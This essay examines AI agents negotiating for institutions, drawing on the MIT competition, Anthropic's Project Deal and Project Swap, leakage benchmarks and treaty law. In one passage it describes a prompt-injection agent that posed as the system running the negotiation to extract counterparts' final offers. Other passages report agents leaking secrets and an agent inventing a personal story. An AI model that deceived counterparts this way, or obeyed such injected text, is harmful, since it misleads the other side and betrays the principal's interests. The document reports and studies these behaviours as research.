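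Officials may be less willing to reveal their domestic limits to the counterpart's agent or a neutral mediator, because a tight limit at home can be an advantage. If downstream's parliament caps the payment at 50 and upstream will still accept 20, splitting the remaining range equally gives a price of 35, instead of 45 without the cap. Downstream's officials therefore have a reason to exaggerate how difficult their parliament is, and the mediator has another private figure it can't check.

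Domestic divisions can also make a deal possible. Putnam describes the Bonn summit of 1978, where West Germany agreed to stimulate its economy and the United States agreed to let domestic oil prices rise. Some officials in each government already wanted what foreign governments were asking for, and the deal helped them win the argument. A delegate that knew only its government's official position would have treated these measures purely as concessions.

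Agencies of the same government can also fail to reach agreements that would benefit both. Graham Allison's *Conceptual Models and the Cuban Missile Crisis* (1969) argues that what looks like a government's decision often results from organisational routines and bargaining among officials. In October 1962, American officials wanted a spy plane to photograph western Cuba. The Air Force and the CIA both wanted to fly the mission, and they argued over it for days while the missile sites went unphotographed. They eventually agreed to use Air Force pilots in CIA aircraft, and the flight took place on 14 October, ten days after officials had discussed the need for it.

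Agencies are likely to have disputes wherever their powers overlap. Jody Freeman and Jim Rossi, in *Agency Coordination in Shared Regulatory Space* (2012), show that Congress often gives several agencies related responsibilities. They favour improving coordination through consultation, written agreements and joint rules over trying to eliminate every overlap. In one of their examples, the environmental and road-safety agencies wrote joint standards for cars' greenhouse gas emissions and fuel economy.

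Agents could do much of the laborious work behind joint rules, such as comparing drafts, finding conflicting definitions and tracking which comments each agency has answered. A neutral mediator might also have proposed on the first morning that Air Force pilots fly CIA aircraft. Both agencies would still have had to accept, and they may have cared more about who would run later flights than about that one.

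## How well do AI agents bargain, and who gains from using them?

Outsiders can't easily tell whether the Air Force or the CIA gained more from that deal, because they don't know the worst terms either agency would have accepted. Researchers avoid this problem by inventing negotiations and giving each side private instructions that assign money or points to the possible outcomes. They can then work out how much the two sides gained together and who got most of it.

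Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues (2025) held a large competition between negotiating agents, which they describe in *Advancing AI Negotiations*. They recruited 253 people from more than 50 countries, some with experience in negotiation and some in computing, and asked each to write instructions for an agent. Every agent ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, so the agents differed only in their instructions. Each agent negotiated with every other agent. The 2025 paper covers about 120,000 negotiations, and the version published in the journal PNAS in 2026 covers more than 180,000, according to MIT Sloan.

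The agents bargained over the sale of a chair, a rental contract and a job offer. The chair sale involved only price, so one side's gain was the other's loss. The rental and the job involved several issues, so the agents could trade concessions. Suppose the two sides in the reservoir talks could also bring the release forward by two weeks, which would cost the upstream side another 5 and be worth another 15 to the downstream side. Agents that consider changing the date as well as the payment would have 60 to divide instead of 50.

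The researchers measured how much value each pair of agents created and how much each agent claimed for itself. They also counted the turns an agent needed to reach agreement and asked its counterpart to rate the experience.

### Warm agents closed more deals

Vaccaro and her colleagues had another model, GPT-4.5, score each set of instructions from 0 to 100 for warmth (friendliness and sympathy for the other side's needs) and dominance (assertive and competitive behaviour). One of the researchers checked a sample of the scores by hand.

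Agents with warmer instructions reached agreement more often in all the scenarios. In the rental and job negotiations, they also earned more points and created more value with their counterparts. But among negotiations that ended in a deal, warm agents earned less than others, and their advantage in creating value was no longer statistically significant. So the warm agents did well mainly because their counterparts stayed until they reached a deal.

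Dominant agents, by contrast, took more of the value when they reached a deal, but the two sides created less of it together. MIT Sloan describes an extreme case, an agent called "The Art of the Deal" whose author told it to use ruthless tactics and care only about winning. Its counterparts walked away so often that it struggled to claim much value. Another agent, "Therapist 2.0", had instructions to build rapport above everything else, and then to use what it learned to get as much value as it could. It closed deals, did well for itself and left its counterparts satisfied.

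Whether an institution should want a warm agent depends on how many deals a tougher one would lose. Suppose a warm agent for the upstream side settles at 40 in nine negotiations out of ten. Upstream's cost is 20, so it gains 20 per deal, or an average of 18 per negotiation. A tougher agent that gets 48 but closes only six deals in ten gains an average of 16.8, which is worse. If it closes seven in ten, its average rises to 19.6, which is better. A retailer with hundreds of suppliers can choose by the average, but officials who negotiate over a reservoir once in ten years get a single result, so they may reasonably accept a lower price for a smaller risk of ending up with nothing. They also need an agent that will walk away when there is no bargaining range, and choosing one by the number of deals it closes could favor an agent that won't.

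Warmth also may not have caused the better results. The researchers did not assign it at random, and people who wrote friendly instructions may also have written clearer or more careful ones. The statistical model accounted for warmth and dominance but not for other qualities of the instructions. A stronger test would vary only the tone of a single set of instructions.

Jared Curhan, one of the researchers, expects warmth to matter less when one side is much stronger. He reasons that a party with very poor alternatives may keep negotiating even if the other side treats it badly, Walsh reports in *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations*. The downstream institution has no other river, so the upstream institution's agent could probably be rude to it without losing the deal.

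The results might be different if the two sides expected to meet again, but each negotiation in the competition was a single encounter. Vaccaro and her colleagues leave open whether the benefits of warmth would build up over repeated talks. Two institutions that share thirty canals will meet every spring, and officials who feel they were pressed too hard over the first canal may be difficult about the other twenty-nine. The ratings agents gave each other are a rough guide to how people would feel, since they correlated at 0.54 with people's ratings (a correlation of 1 would mean that the two moved together exactly). But we can't tell from a rating given after one conversation whether an official will hold a grudge for years.

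### Careful preparation and a stolen bottom line

The overall winner, "NegoMate", prepared before it made an offer. Its author told it to work out its role and objectives, how much each issue mattered, and which prices it could accept, including the price at which it should walk away. It then had to consider what the other side probably wanted and compare several strategies. In the reservoir talks, an agent with these instructions would write down that its limit is 60, that an earlier date is worth 15 to its principal, and that upstream probably cares most about winter power. The author also added safeguards to stop counterparts from obtaining these notes.

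Negotiation textbooks have given people the same advice for decades. NegoMate could go through the full preparation routine before each of its nearly 400 negotiations, whereas a tired official may skip a step. Vaccaro and her colleagues report that it reached agreement in 81 per cent of them. It did better than 99 per cent of agents at creating value, 93 per cent at claiming it, and 97 per cent at leaving the other side satisfied. We can't tell from one winner which of its instructions produced these results. But this kind of preparation is easy to repeat, so it would suit the thirty canals well.

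The agent that claimed the most value for itself, "Inject+Voss", used prompt injection, which means sending text that the counterpart treats as an order. Its message looked like an instruction from the system running the negotiation. The agent used it to request three offers, from an opening bid to a best and final one, and promised that the answers "will not be visible to me, so be as honest as possible". Once it had the final offer, it met anything worse with a question recommended by the negotiation coach Chris Voss, "how am I supposed to do that?"

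If upstream's agent tricked downstream's agent into revealing its authorised limit of 60, upstream could hold out for 60. Downstream would then gain 10 instead of the 25 it would get from an equal split. Downstream's agent couldn't leak the full 70, though, unless officials had told it that figure.

Inject+Voss did not win the competition overall because the ranking took account of counterparts' ratings, and its ratings were in the bottom 4 per cent. Negotiations between governments have no scoring system to penalise such methods. Upstream would keep its good deal without penalty unless the downstream officials found the trick in the transcript and then decided to make the next negotiation harder for upstream.

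Current models may be harder to fool than GPT-4o-mini. The researchers chose it partly because it followed instructions more faithfully than other OpenAI models in pilot tests, which might also make it more likely to follow a fake one. But Vaccaro and her colleagues think such techniques may already be influencing commercial systems. The person who wrote Inject+Voss reported working for a company that sells AI negotiation services to large corporations.

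None of this shows that agents negotiate better than people. The researchers also had 259 people bargain against the agents in 1,550 negotiations, but at the time of the 2025 paper they were still collecting data and could not yet rank the agents reliably. Curhan thinks AI negotiators can do some things people can't, but that others can exploit them in ways that would not work on a person. For example, a diplomat would probably not reveal her final offer in reply to a note promising that the other side would not look.

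### When a third party joins

Every negotiation in the competition had two sides. A third side makes bargaining harder, even when the arithmetic is simple. Suppose a riverbank town can block the release and wants at least 10 for the flooding it would suffer. The water is worth 70 to downstream and upstream needs 20, so after the town's 10 there is still 40 to share. But if downstream's agent has already promised upstream 65, it has only 5 left to offer the town, which will block the release. The agent has to account for the town's demand before it settles with upstream.

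In *Cooperation, Competition, and Maliciousness* (2023), Abdelnabi and colleagues tested language models on negotiation games with several parties and several issues. Each party had its own secret scores for the possible outcomes, and some versions included a greedy or hostile player. GPT-3.5 mostly failed, and GPT-4 did better but still fell short. Those models are now several generations old, so the results are a poor guide to what agents could do today. The games are still useful because researchers can add parties or issues and see when the agents stop finding deals that everyone would accept.

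Real talks between governments would be harder to score than a game in which the researcher assigns the points. Ministries may disagree until the day of the signing about what an earlier release or a seat on the river commission is worth.

### Stronger models got better prices

The MIT competition varied the agents' instructions but not the model. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, also varied the model in *Project Deal* (2026). In December 2025, 69 employees in its San Francisco office let agents buy and sell belongings for them. Claude first interviewed each person for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how their agent should behave. Each agent had 100 dollars to spend. The agents then posted listings, haggled and closed deals without consulting anyone.

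The company ran the market four times in parallel with the same people and goods. In two runs, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's strongest model. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest, instead. Only the deals from one all-Opus run were carried out, and the participants didn't know which run it was. The agents in that run closed 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, and people then exchanged the goods in person, including snowboards and ping-pong balls.

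People with an Opus agent completed about two more deals than people with a Haiku agent. For the same item, sellers with an Opus agent received $2.68 more on average, and buyers with one paid $2.45 less. The average price was about $20, so each difference was roughly 12 or 13 per cent. In one case, a Haiku agent sold a broken folding bike for $38, and an Opus agent sold the same bike for the same owner to the same buyer for $65.

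The agents chose whom to deal with, so part of Opus's apparent skill at haggling may have been skill at finding keen buyers. The participants were also volunteers from one company, trading goods that mostly cost less than a restaurant meal, so it would be a mistake to apply the 13 per cent figure to a negotiation over the price of a river's water. But it seems likely that the choice of model can affect who gets the better terms, and an institution would want to know that before buying an agent.

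If both sides upgrade, most of the advantage on price disappears, because the seller's agent pushes the price up and the buyer's agent pushes it back down. The two estimates together imply that a deal between two Opus agents would cost only about 23 cents more than one between two Haiku agents. Two governments could therefore each spend heavily on a stronger agent and still agree on about the same payment, though neither would want to be the only one that didn't upgrade. The spending would produce a joint benefit only if the stronger agents also found better packages, such as the earlier release date.

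Telling an agent to be aggressive made little difference in Project Deal. Aggressive buyers did not pay less. Aggressive sellers received about $6 more per item, but their asking prices were also about $26 higher. Once Anthropic accounted for the asking price, the remaining effect was small and could easily have been chance.

Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), a more controlled sequel, found the same pattern. Employees in six offices (201 of them, according to Clubic's *Les agents IA négocient à votre place*) each brought a book to give away, and their agents traded the books for them. Half the agents had instructions to be ruthless, and half had to look out for everyone getting a book as well. The ruthless agents scored 0.02 higher on what Realtid's *AI ska förhandla din lön* describes as a scale from 0 to 1. Using Opus instead of Haiku added 0.12, six times as much.

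This result is compatible with the MIT competition, where instructions accounted for the differences in results. Nothing else could vary in that competition, and participants had days to test and refine what they wrote. In Project Deal, most of the instructions were a few remarks in a short interview. "Be aggressive" is also much vaguer than NegoMate's routine of working out priorities and limits. An institution would be sensible to care about both the model and the mandate, and to put more effort into the mandate's substance than its tone.

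### Whether anyone noticed the worse deals

Participants in Project Deal rated the fairness of each deal from 1 to 7, where 4 meant it favoured neither side. Deals by Opus agents averaged 4.05 and deals by Haiku agents averaged 4.06. People with Opus agents were slightly more satisfied with their deals, but the difference was not statistically significant. Anthropic concludes that people with weaker agents did not seem to notice their disadvantage.

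The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence on prices. Twenty-eight people had Haiku in one mixed run and Opus in the other, and Anthropic asked them to rank the results without telling them which model had produced which. Seventeen preferred the Opus results and 11 preferred the Haiku results. At least 20 would have had to prefer Opus for the usual statistical test to rule out chance, so some may well have noticed a difference that the survey was too small to detect.

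Still, someone with a weaker agent might not notice the disadvantage. The person who received 38 dollars for a broken bike had no reason to suspect that another agent would have got 65. Participants at least saw the results of all four runs before they filled in the survey, whereas a ministry would see only one. If downstream's agent came back with a price of 52, officials who had authorised 60 might be pleased, and they would never find out that a better agent could have settled at 40.

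Officials could rehearse the negotiation with several models and compare the results. This would show which model bargains best against a simulated upstream party, although the real one might behave differently. They could also have an experienced negotiator review the transcript. The review might take a few days, which seems worthwhile for an agreement that may last ten years.

### Playing a part or serving an interest

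An agent can bargain well and still serve its principal badly if it has misunderstood what the principal wants. Project Swap tested agents' understanding by asking each participant to rank ten books, then comparing that ranking with one the agent had made after a chat of about five minutes. The two rankings put 61 per cent of pairs of books in the same order, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing. Anthropic, which ran the project, calls this surprisingly good for such a short conversation. It also found that the market fell short mostly because the agents lacked information about the people they represented, and much less because of how they traded.

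According to Clubic, the scores behind the 0.02 and the 0.12 came from Claude's own ranking of the books. The stronger model, Opus, was therefore better at getting the books that Claude thought the person it represented would like. If Claude was wrong about someone's taste, the agent could raise its score by winning a book that the person did not want.

This problem is harder for governments to fix because an institution, unlike a reader choosing a book, may not have decided what it prefers. Anthropic's researchers suggest, according to Realtid, that agents may need to be tested on whether they have understood their client. A ministry could ask its agent to rank twenty possible packages for the reservoir and compare the list with its officials' own ranking. If the energy and finance ministries produced different lists, officials would discover the disagreement before the talks began.

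Language models are very good at playing characters, and an agent can also drift from its principal's interest by playing one that the principal didn't ask for. One participant in Project Deal asked for an agent that talked like an exasperated cowboy down on his luck, and the agent kept this up while it sold a toy dog and bought a bike. This was harmless because the participant had requested it. But another agent, while arranging an outing with a colleague's dog, said it had been busy moving into a new home. Anthropic suspects that the model had slipped into playing a person chatting online.

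If officials tell an agent that it represents an agriculture ministry, it may defend every litre of water for farmers because that is how such ministries tend to behave in the text it was trained on. The current minister might happily give up some of that water in return for a new rail line. The agent should follow a mandate that clearly allows this trade, but if the mandate is vague, it may fall back on the stereotype.

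Officials could test for this by giving the agent the same figures and limits several times and changing only the name of the institution. If the agent settles for different terms when told it represents a finance ministry, it is responding to the name. They could also keep the name and reverse the priorities, to see whether the agent follows its instructions or continues to argue for the farmers.

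### What a small delegation could gain

Michelle Vaccaro, who led the MIT study, thinks AI agents could help people who could never afford a professional negotiator. In remarks to the Financial Times, reported in NDTV Profit's *Can AI Get You A Better Deal?*, she also warns that people who already have money could benefit instead if the best systems are available mainly to them.

Both outcomes seem possible for governments. A small state may send three people to talks where a large one sends thirty, and those three can't read every draft or attend every meeting. An agent that reads the drafts overnight and prepares as thoroughly as NegoMate would help them more than it would help a delegation that already has specialists for each chapter. The nine African delegations that prepared for climate talks with a shared AI system hoped for a similar benefit, but the project did not measure whether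 they won better terms.

The experiments suggest that such help has limits. Project Swap's agents fell short mainly because they didn't know enough about their principals, and a ministry with three experts may not have time to brief an agent properly or check its work. A small state may also lack the records needed to write a good mandate, such as ten years of river measurements.

Access to the strongest models could also matter. OpenAI and Meta already require paid subscriptions for some uses of their personal agents, according to Clubic. Almost any foreign ministry could pay for a subscription, but it would have less control over the agent's behavior than if it built its own, which a large state might have the staff to do. NDTV Profit, citing the Financial Times, reports that Anthropic is consulting law firms about norms for agents that negotiate, including how often they should check with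 the user. If a small state and a large one both rented their agents from the same company, that company's norms would influence how hard each side bargained.

A direct test would be fairly simple. Researchers could have three-person delegations negotiate the same simulated treaty against fifteen-person ones, assign agents to some of the small delegations at random, and compare the terms that small delegations obtain with and without agents. Ideally, a parliament would also have to approve the result, since in the competition and in both of Anthropic's markets a deal was complete once the agents agreed.

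## Can agents share information without exposing secrets?

To prepare well for a negotiation, an agent needs information its principal would rather keep from the other side, such as the 60 million that downstream's officials have authorised. Sharing some of the agent's information with the other side would help the talks. Officials also have to choose what to share, and they often say little because they can't take a fact back once the other side has heard it.

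In 1962 the economist Kenneth Arrow described this disclosure problem for inventions. A buyer won't pay for an idea without seeing it, but no longer needs to pay after seeing it. *NDAI Agreements* (Stephenson, Miller and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of John Harrison, the English clockmaker who found a way to measure longitude at sea. After he showed officials his clock, they kept changing the conditions for the reward Britain had promised, and he waited about forty years for it.

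Suppose downstream's hydrologists find a way to time the release so that it costs upstream 5 instead of 20. They would like a lower price in return. Upstream won't cut its price for a method it hasn't seen, and once it has seen the method, it can use it without paying and still ask for 45. The hydrologists may therefore keep quiet, and the two sides together would miss out on a saving of 15.

An agent might avoid this problem because people can erase its memory. If upstream sends an engineer to study the method, she will remember it. Upstream could instead send a copy of a language model that reads the method, reports "this would save you about 15", and is then deleted along with everything it read. In *Conditional Recall*, Schlegel and Sun (2025) study what parties could gain if they could commit to forgetting in this way. They imagine two countries that each send a general to inspect the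 other's weapons, settle their dispute based on what the generals saw, and make the generals forget the details.

In 1904, Japan couldn't convince Russia of its strength without giving away its plans. Agents that shared only a conclusion and then deleted the secrets behind it could have helped. But even the conclusion that Japan was stronger than Russia thought might have led Russia to send reinforcements. Each side also needs a reason to believe that the other's agent deleted the secrets, since the agent's owner could have kept a copy.

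### Proving a fact without showing the figure

An agent can avoid that worry by never handing over the secret. Suppose downstream values the water at only 30 this year and is about to give up because it fears the release would cost upstream more. Upstream could keep the talks going by proving that its cost is below 30 without revealing the exact figure. This is called selective disclosure.

First, an auditor examines the grid's records and digitally signs the cost, 20. Upstream's software then produces a zero-knowledge proof, a mathematical object that is practically impossible to construct unless the signed number is below 30. Downstream's software checks the proof and learns nothing else about the number. Both sides have to trust the cryptography, the software and, above all, the auditor, because the proof would work just as well if the signed figure were wrong. The proof itself doesn't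 need AI, though an agent could suggest which facts are worth proving.

Being able to prove something can also put pressure on a party that would rather say nothing. If upstream's cost were 60, it would want to prove that its cost was above 50 to justify a higher price. If it declines, downstream can guess that the cost is 50 or less. Schlegel and Sun point to older economic models in which this reasoning forces parties to reveal even unfavorable facts.

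### Calculating with hidden figures

Secure multi-party computation lets several institutions calculate a result together while each keeps its own figure hidden. Suppose three districts want to know how much water they need in total. Each splits its figure into three random-looking numbers that add up to it, keeps one, and sends one to each of the others. Each district then adds up the three numbers it holds and announces the sum. The three sums add up to the total, but no district has seen another's figure.

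The districts don't have to trust a central body with their data, but they do have to trust each other to follow the procedure and enter true figures. Two districts could also work together to find the third's need by subtracting their own figures from the total.

A similar problem arises with prices. Upstream and downstream could use a more elaborate version to calculate the price halfway between 20 and 70 without showing anyone either number. But upstream knows its own cost is 20, so it can work out from the answer, 45, that downstream's value is 70. Even a perfectly secure calculation could reveal the secret through its result. The two sides would expose less if they first chose a price to test and then checked only whether both would accept it.

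### Letting agents talk in a sealed environment

These methods suit questions that people can reduce to a formula. Judging whether the hydrologists' method would work requires examining it at more length, and possibly arguing about it. Stephenson and colleagues propose that the two sides' agents do this inside a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a computer chip that is meant to stop even the computer's owner from reading what runs there. The chip also issues an attestation, a certificate that identifies the program running inside.

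Under an NDAI agreement (a play on NDA, or non-disclosure agreement), both sides would first check the program and its certificate. Downstream would give its agent the method, and upstream would give its agent a limit on what the agent may concede. The agents would then examine the method and bargain. If both accepted, the program would release the method to upstream and the payment to downstream. If either refused, the program would delete the whole session. If the agents split the saving of 15 equally, the price of the water would fall from 45 to 37.5.

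The two sides would have to trust the chip's maker, the program and the agents' judgement. Schlegel and Sun note that researchers have already broken into such chips, for example by timing how they use memory. Stephenson and colleagues suggest splitting the secret among several providers, so that a set number of them would have to collude to recover it. By their formula, a provider that has an even chance of getting caught, and would pay a penalty of 10 million if it were, can safely hold a secret worth up to 10 million. If three such providers would have to collude, the limit rises to 210 million. The scheme is less reassuring between states, because a government could order a provider on its territory to open the system and shield it from the penalty.

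Forethought sketches a simpler arrangement with a single AI auditor. Two organisations agree on questions, and the auditor examines one side's data and asks for anything that seems missing. It reports its answers to both, along with how confident it is that nobody withheld or doctored the evidence, and the operator deletes the data. This would suit a question such as whether the upstream side released the water. Forethought also warns that confidential coordination could help people fix prices or plot a coup. Even for honest officials, the deletion could conflict with their duty to keep records, and a parliament might reasonably want to know why its government turned a deal down.

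The agents also have to make use of the protection. In *Security awareness in LLM agents*, Bottazzi and Park (2026) had ten language models answer an investor's questions about an invention, and scored how much they revealed on a scale from 0 to 1. The average was 0.30 when the models were told the environment was not secure and 0.45 when they were only told that it was. A passed security check raised the average only to 0.47, while a failed one cut it to 0.09. The models differed a lot after a passed check. Compared with when they were only told the environment was secure, Claude Sonnet 4.6 revealed more than twice as much and GPT-4o revealed about 71 per cent less.

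The researchers simulated the check to save time and money, so none of the agents ran in a real sealed environment. Still, it seems a counterpart could get some agents to reveal more just by claiming the conversation was secure. It would be safer to have ordinary software verify the certificate before giving the agent any secrets.

Forgetting can also affect the next negotiation. Suppose upstream has spare water that costs it nothing to release and sells it to downstream two years running. The water is worth the same to downstream each year, anywhere from 0 to 100, but upstream doesn't know how much. If upstream remembers the first sale, it charges 30 and then, if downstream buys, 60. Downstream therefore buys in the first year only if the water is worth at least 60 to it. Upstream earns an average total of 45 over the two years, according to Schlegel and Sun's calculation scaled to these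 numbers. If upstream could prove that it forgets, it would charge 50 each year and earn an average total of 50. But downstream's average gain would fall from 32.5 to 25, so an offer to forget may not benefit downstream.

### What verified figures would change

In the earlier example with hidden figures, upstream's cost was 20 or 60, downstream's value was 30 or 70, and each side could gain by lying. A neutral agent in a sealed environment could check the grid's records and the crop reports and announce either a price halfway between the two figures or "no deal". Since neither side could lie about its figure, all three worthwhile deals would go ahead. The average gain would be 17.5, compared with about 16.7 under the best voluntary scheme without verification and 15 under a standing price of 25.

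With these numbers, verification adds only 2.5 a year to what a standing price achieves, and building and auditing the sealed system might cost more than that. Verification would be worth more where the two sides know less about each other, or where they would otherwise bluff until the talks collapsed.

Upstream and downstream would also have to sign up before either knew its figure for the year. If downstream already knows that its value is 70, it can expect to gain 15 with verified figures but 22.5 with the standing price, so it would refuse to sign up. And the agent could verify only part of upstream's cost. The grid's records show the price of lost electricity, but not how much the minister's promise to the town beside the dam is worth.

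### What agents give away in conversation

Most agents don't negotiate in sealed environments, and some tell the counterpart their secrets. *Faithful Delegates?* (Liu, 2026) presents a test called SovereignNegotiation-Bench, which, despite its name, covers refunds, bills and private sales and involves no governments. The 17 models tested, all freely downloadable, revealed their principal's limit in between 2 and 80 per cent of negotiations. One agent asked an internet company for a credit of 165 dollars, added that its client would complain to the regulator if she got less than 145, and received exactly 145.

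Liu also measured how much an agent loses by stating its limit. A simple rule-based agent secured 70 per cent of the available gain on average, but none when it stated its limit. Two language models lost about 30 per cent of the available gain by stating theirs, in negotiations that ended in a deal either way. These losses are close to a worst case, because the counterpart was a program designed to exploit any limit it learned, which current language models often fail to do. But a government negotiating over a river should probably plan for a counterpart that will exploit any limit it discloses.

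Telling agents to keep information private helps much more in some cases than in others. *MAGPIE* (Juneja, Pasupulati and colleagues, 2025) tested groups of three to seven agents on 200 negotiations in which the private facts mattered to the outcome. In one, a public commissioner, two energy companies and an environmental group had to agree on a renewable power project. The commissioner's agent told one of the companies why he was in a hurry, even though he had wanted to keep the reason secret.

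| Model | Private facts leaked without a warning | Leaked when told which facts to protect |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 35.1% | 25.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 35.7% | 31.6% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 39.5% | 32.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 56.0% | 50.7% |
| GPT-4 | 61.4% | 56.0% |

Most of these leaks were hints. When told what to protect, GPT-5 fully revealed only 5 per cent of the facts. In *Trilemma* (2026), which tested newer models, the wording of the confidentiality instruction made much more difference. Of 140 agents, 99 revealed a private preference without an instruction, 41 with a moderate one and 2 with a strict one. The strict wording did less to stop agents from admitting that they were unprepared for a task (35 did so without an instruction and 23 with the strict one). Officials should therefore test an agent with each kind of secret they want it to protect.

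Longer conversations give an agent more chances to leak secrets. *Loose Lips* (Sharma, Hussain and colleagues, 2026) found that small open models leaked up to three times as much over six turns as over one. The models that shared more of what a task required also leaked more. The best of them shared 46 per cent of the necessary facts and leaked about 5 per cent of the private ones, while Llama 3.1 8B shared 25 per cent and leaked under 1 per cent. In groups of agents, *Topology Matters* (2025) found that leakage rose sharply in the first two or three rounds and then levelled off, so stopping the talks after ten rounds may be too late to prevent most leaks.

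An agent can also leak a secret through other agents on its own side. Downstream's negotiating agent might pass the limit of 60 to a drafting agent, which passes it to one that writes press releases. In *When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel*, Ogundoyin and Ikram (2026) ran the same tasks with different arrangements of agents and found that disclosure to the added agents rose from zero to as much as 52 per cent, without any attack. They built a filter that checks who is about to receive each item. It cut unauthorised disclosure from 97 to 29 per cent and let through 94 per cent of the authorised messages. Blanking out everything sensitive stopped about as many leaks but let through only 21 per cent of the authorised messages. When the filter failed, it was nearly always because it hadn't detected the secret.

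An agent that never mentions its limit can still reveal it through its offers. If downstream's agent offers 40, then 52, then 58, upstream can guess that it will stop near 60. Rani (2026), in *Behavioral Privacy Leakage in Agentic Negotiation*, trained programs to make such guesses in 3,000 simulated negotiations, and they came close to the hidden limit about 82 per cent of the time. Adding random variation to the offers cut this to between 33 and 40 per cent, while the share of successful negotiations fell from 97 to 90 per cent. The simulated agents always moved towards their limit along a smooth curve, which made their limits unusually easy to guess. A simpler protection is to give the agent a mandate that stops short of the reservation value. If downstream's true limit is 70 but its agent may go only to 60, the offers point to 60.

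Attempts to stop agents from stating secrets outright have had mixed results. Liu tried several defences on one model, and a checklist of the agent's duties made no clear difference. Another set of instructions reduced breaches but also cut the share of negotiations that ended in a deal from 59 to 26 per cent. The surest protection is to withhold the secret from the agent, but an agent that doesn't know the worst terms it may accept can't tell when to walk away.

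### Records about citizens

Some secrets belong to individuals rather than to the institutions that are negotiating. To show what the water is worth, the downstream agent might request individual farmers' tax returns, but the law limits what one public body may do with records that another collected.

In the United States, the Privacy Act of 1974 forbids a federal agency from disclosing a person's record to another agency without the person's written consent, unless an exception applies. One broad exception covers "routine uses" that are compatible with the purpose for which the agency collected the record. Congress added rules on computer matching in 1988. Before agencies compare databases, for example to check who qualifies for a benefit, they need a written agreement that sets out the purpose, the records involved and how long the agencies will keep those records. They must also generally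 verify a match independently and let the person contest it before they stop a payment.

Under the purpose limitation rule in the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, an institution that collects personal data for one purpose may not use it for an incompatible one unless the person consents or a law that meets certain conditions allows it. People also have a right to be told when institutions share their data. In the *Bara* case of 2015, decided under the older rules, Romania's tax authority had passed people's income data to the health insurance fund, and the EU's Court of Justice held that the authorities could not do this without informing them.

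President Trump's executive order of March 2025 told agency heads to give designated federal officials full and prompt access to unclassified records, and to make it easier to share and combine those records across agencies, in order to find waste and fraud. It also sought unfettered access to data from state programmes that receive federal money. The order applies only as far as the law allows, so the Privacy Act still binds the agencies.

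Public agencies have good reasons to share more information. A benefits office that can't see death records will go on paying people who have died. Two ministries that keep separate river data may argue for months over figures they could have compared in an afternoon, and a farmer hit by drought may have to prove the same losses to three offices.

But the barriers also stop the state from building a full picture of a person's income, health, family and movements, which officials could use against critics or minorities. And people may stop giving accurate information if they can't tell where it will end up. In April 2025, the US Treasury and the Department of Homeland Security signed an agreement that let immigration officials request addresses from tax records. Immigrants had given those addresses to pay tax, and some may now decide that filing a return is too risky.

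Selective disclosure could ease part of this dispute. A drought fund needs to know whether a farmer's income fell by more than a third, and the tax office could answer yes or no without sending the farmer's tax return. This works less well for investigators who don't yet know what they are looking for, and enough yes-or-no answers about one person can add up to a profile.

An agent could collect those answers by querying many databases without copying a file. European law would still apply, because the regulation's definition of processing includes retrieving and consulting data. The Privacy Act's general rule also covers disclosure "by any means of communication".

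The American matching rules are less clear. They cover computerised comparisons of databases for listed purposes, such as checking eligibility for benefits. They probably cover an agent that looks up one applicant in two agencies' systems to check eligibility. But if an official asks the agent whether anything about the applicant seems odd, that purpose may not be on the list. The rules also generally exempt comparisons within a single agency's databases, so moving several databases into one agency could exempt later searches.

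Even where the rules apply, they assume officials can describe a comparison before it happens. An agent chooses its next query after reading the last answer, so nobody can list the queries in advance. It may also infer something that no database contains. Ogundoyin and Ikram describe earlier work in which an attacker combined harmless answers from several agents to work out facts that no agent had stated. Each office's log would record one permitted lookup, and only someone who read all the logs together could see that the agent had built a profile.

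## Can an AI agent legally bind the institution it acts for?

Suppose downstream's agent offers 48 million for the water and upstream's agent accepts. Whether downstream now owes the money depends on the kind of deal. Treaties, agreements between ministries and commercial contracts have different rules about who can make a promise for whom and whether a person has to approve what the agent agreed to. None of these rules makes the agent itself a party to the deal.

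### Treaties between states

The main rules are in the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969). Under Article 7, a head of state, head of government or foreign minister can commit the state to a treaty by virtue of the office. An ambassador can settle the wording of a treaty with the host country but needs further authority to consent to it. Most other people need "full powers", which the Convention defines as a document in which a state designates a person to represent it. The document isn't needed if the states' practice shows that they meant to do without it.

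The drafters presumably had humans in mind. A foreign ministry could try to issue full powers to a program, but the other state would be unwise to rely on them. If an agent accepts a price that nobody with authority has agreed to, the acceptance has no legal effect under Article 8 unless the state later confirms it. A state can confirm through its conduct, without a formal document. If the downstream state pays the first instalment and waters its fields, it will struggle to argue that there was never a deal.

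States could still give agents a binding role by agreeing to it in advance. For example, two foreign ministers could sign a treaty that sets each year's payment at whatever figure between 25 and 60 their agents agree on by 1 May. The figure would bind both states because the ministers had consented to the method.

Once an authorised person has consented to a treaty, the state can rarely withdraw that consent, though the Convention lists some grounds for doing so. Article 48 covers errors about a fact that was an essential basis for the state's consent. For example, both sides might have believed that a reservoir held enough water for a July release when silt had filled half of it. But a state can't use this ground if it contributed to the error or had reason to suspect it, and a state whose officials passed on their AI agent's wrong figure without checking it probably did contribute.

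Article 49 covers fraud by another negotiating state, such as falsified river measurements. It applies less clearly to prompt injection like that used in the MIT competition to get agents to reveal their final offers. A state whose agent revealed its limit still knew what terms it was accepting, so it would have to show that the trick led it to agree.

Article 46 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties lets a state contest its consent to a treaty if that consent broke its own law on who may conclude treaties. The breach must concern a rule of fundamental importance and be obvious to any state acting normally and in good faith. Nigeria argued that a 1975 maritime boundary agreement did not bind it because its ruling council had never approved what its head of state signed. The International Court of Justice rejected the argument in *Cameroon v. Nigeria* in 2002, partly because states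 have no general duty to keep track of each other's constitutional law.

### Acts beyond instructions

A state can be responsible for what its agent did even if the agent lacked the authority to bind it to a treaty. The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, set out the rules in its *Draft Articles on the Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001). The articles are not a treaty, but international courts often rely on them. Under Article 7, what a state organ does in its official capacity counts as the state's act "even if it exceeds its authority or contravenes instructions".

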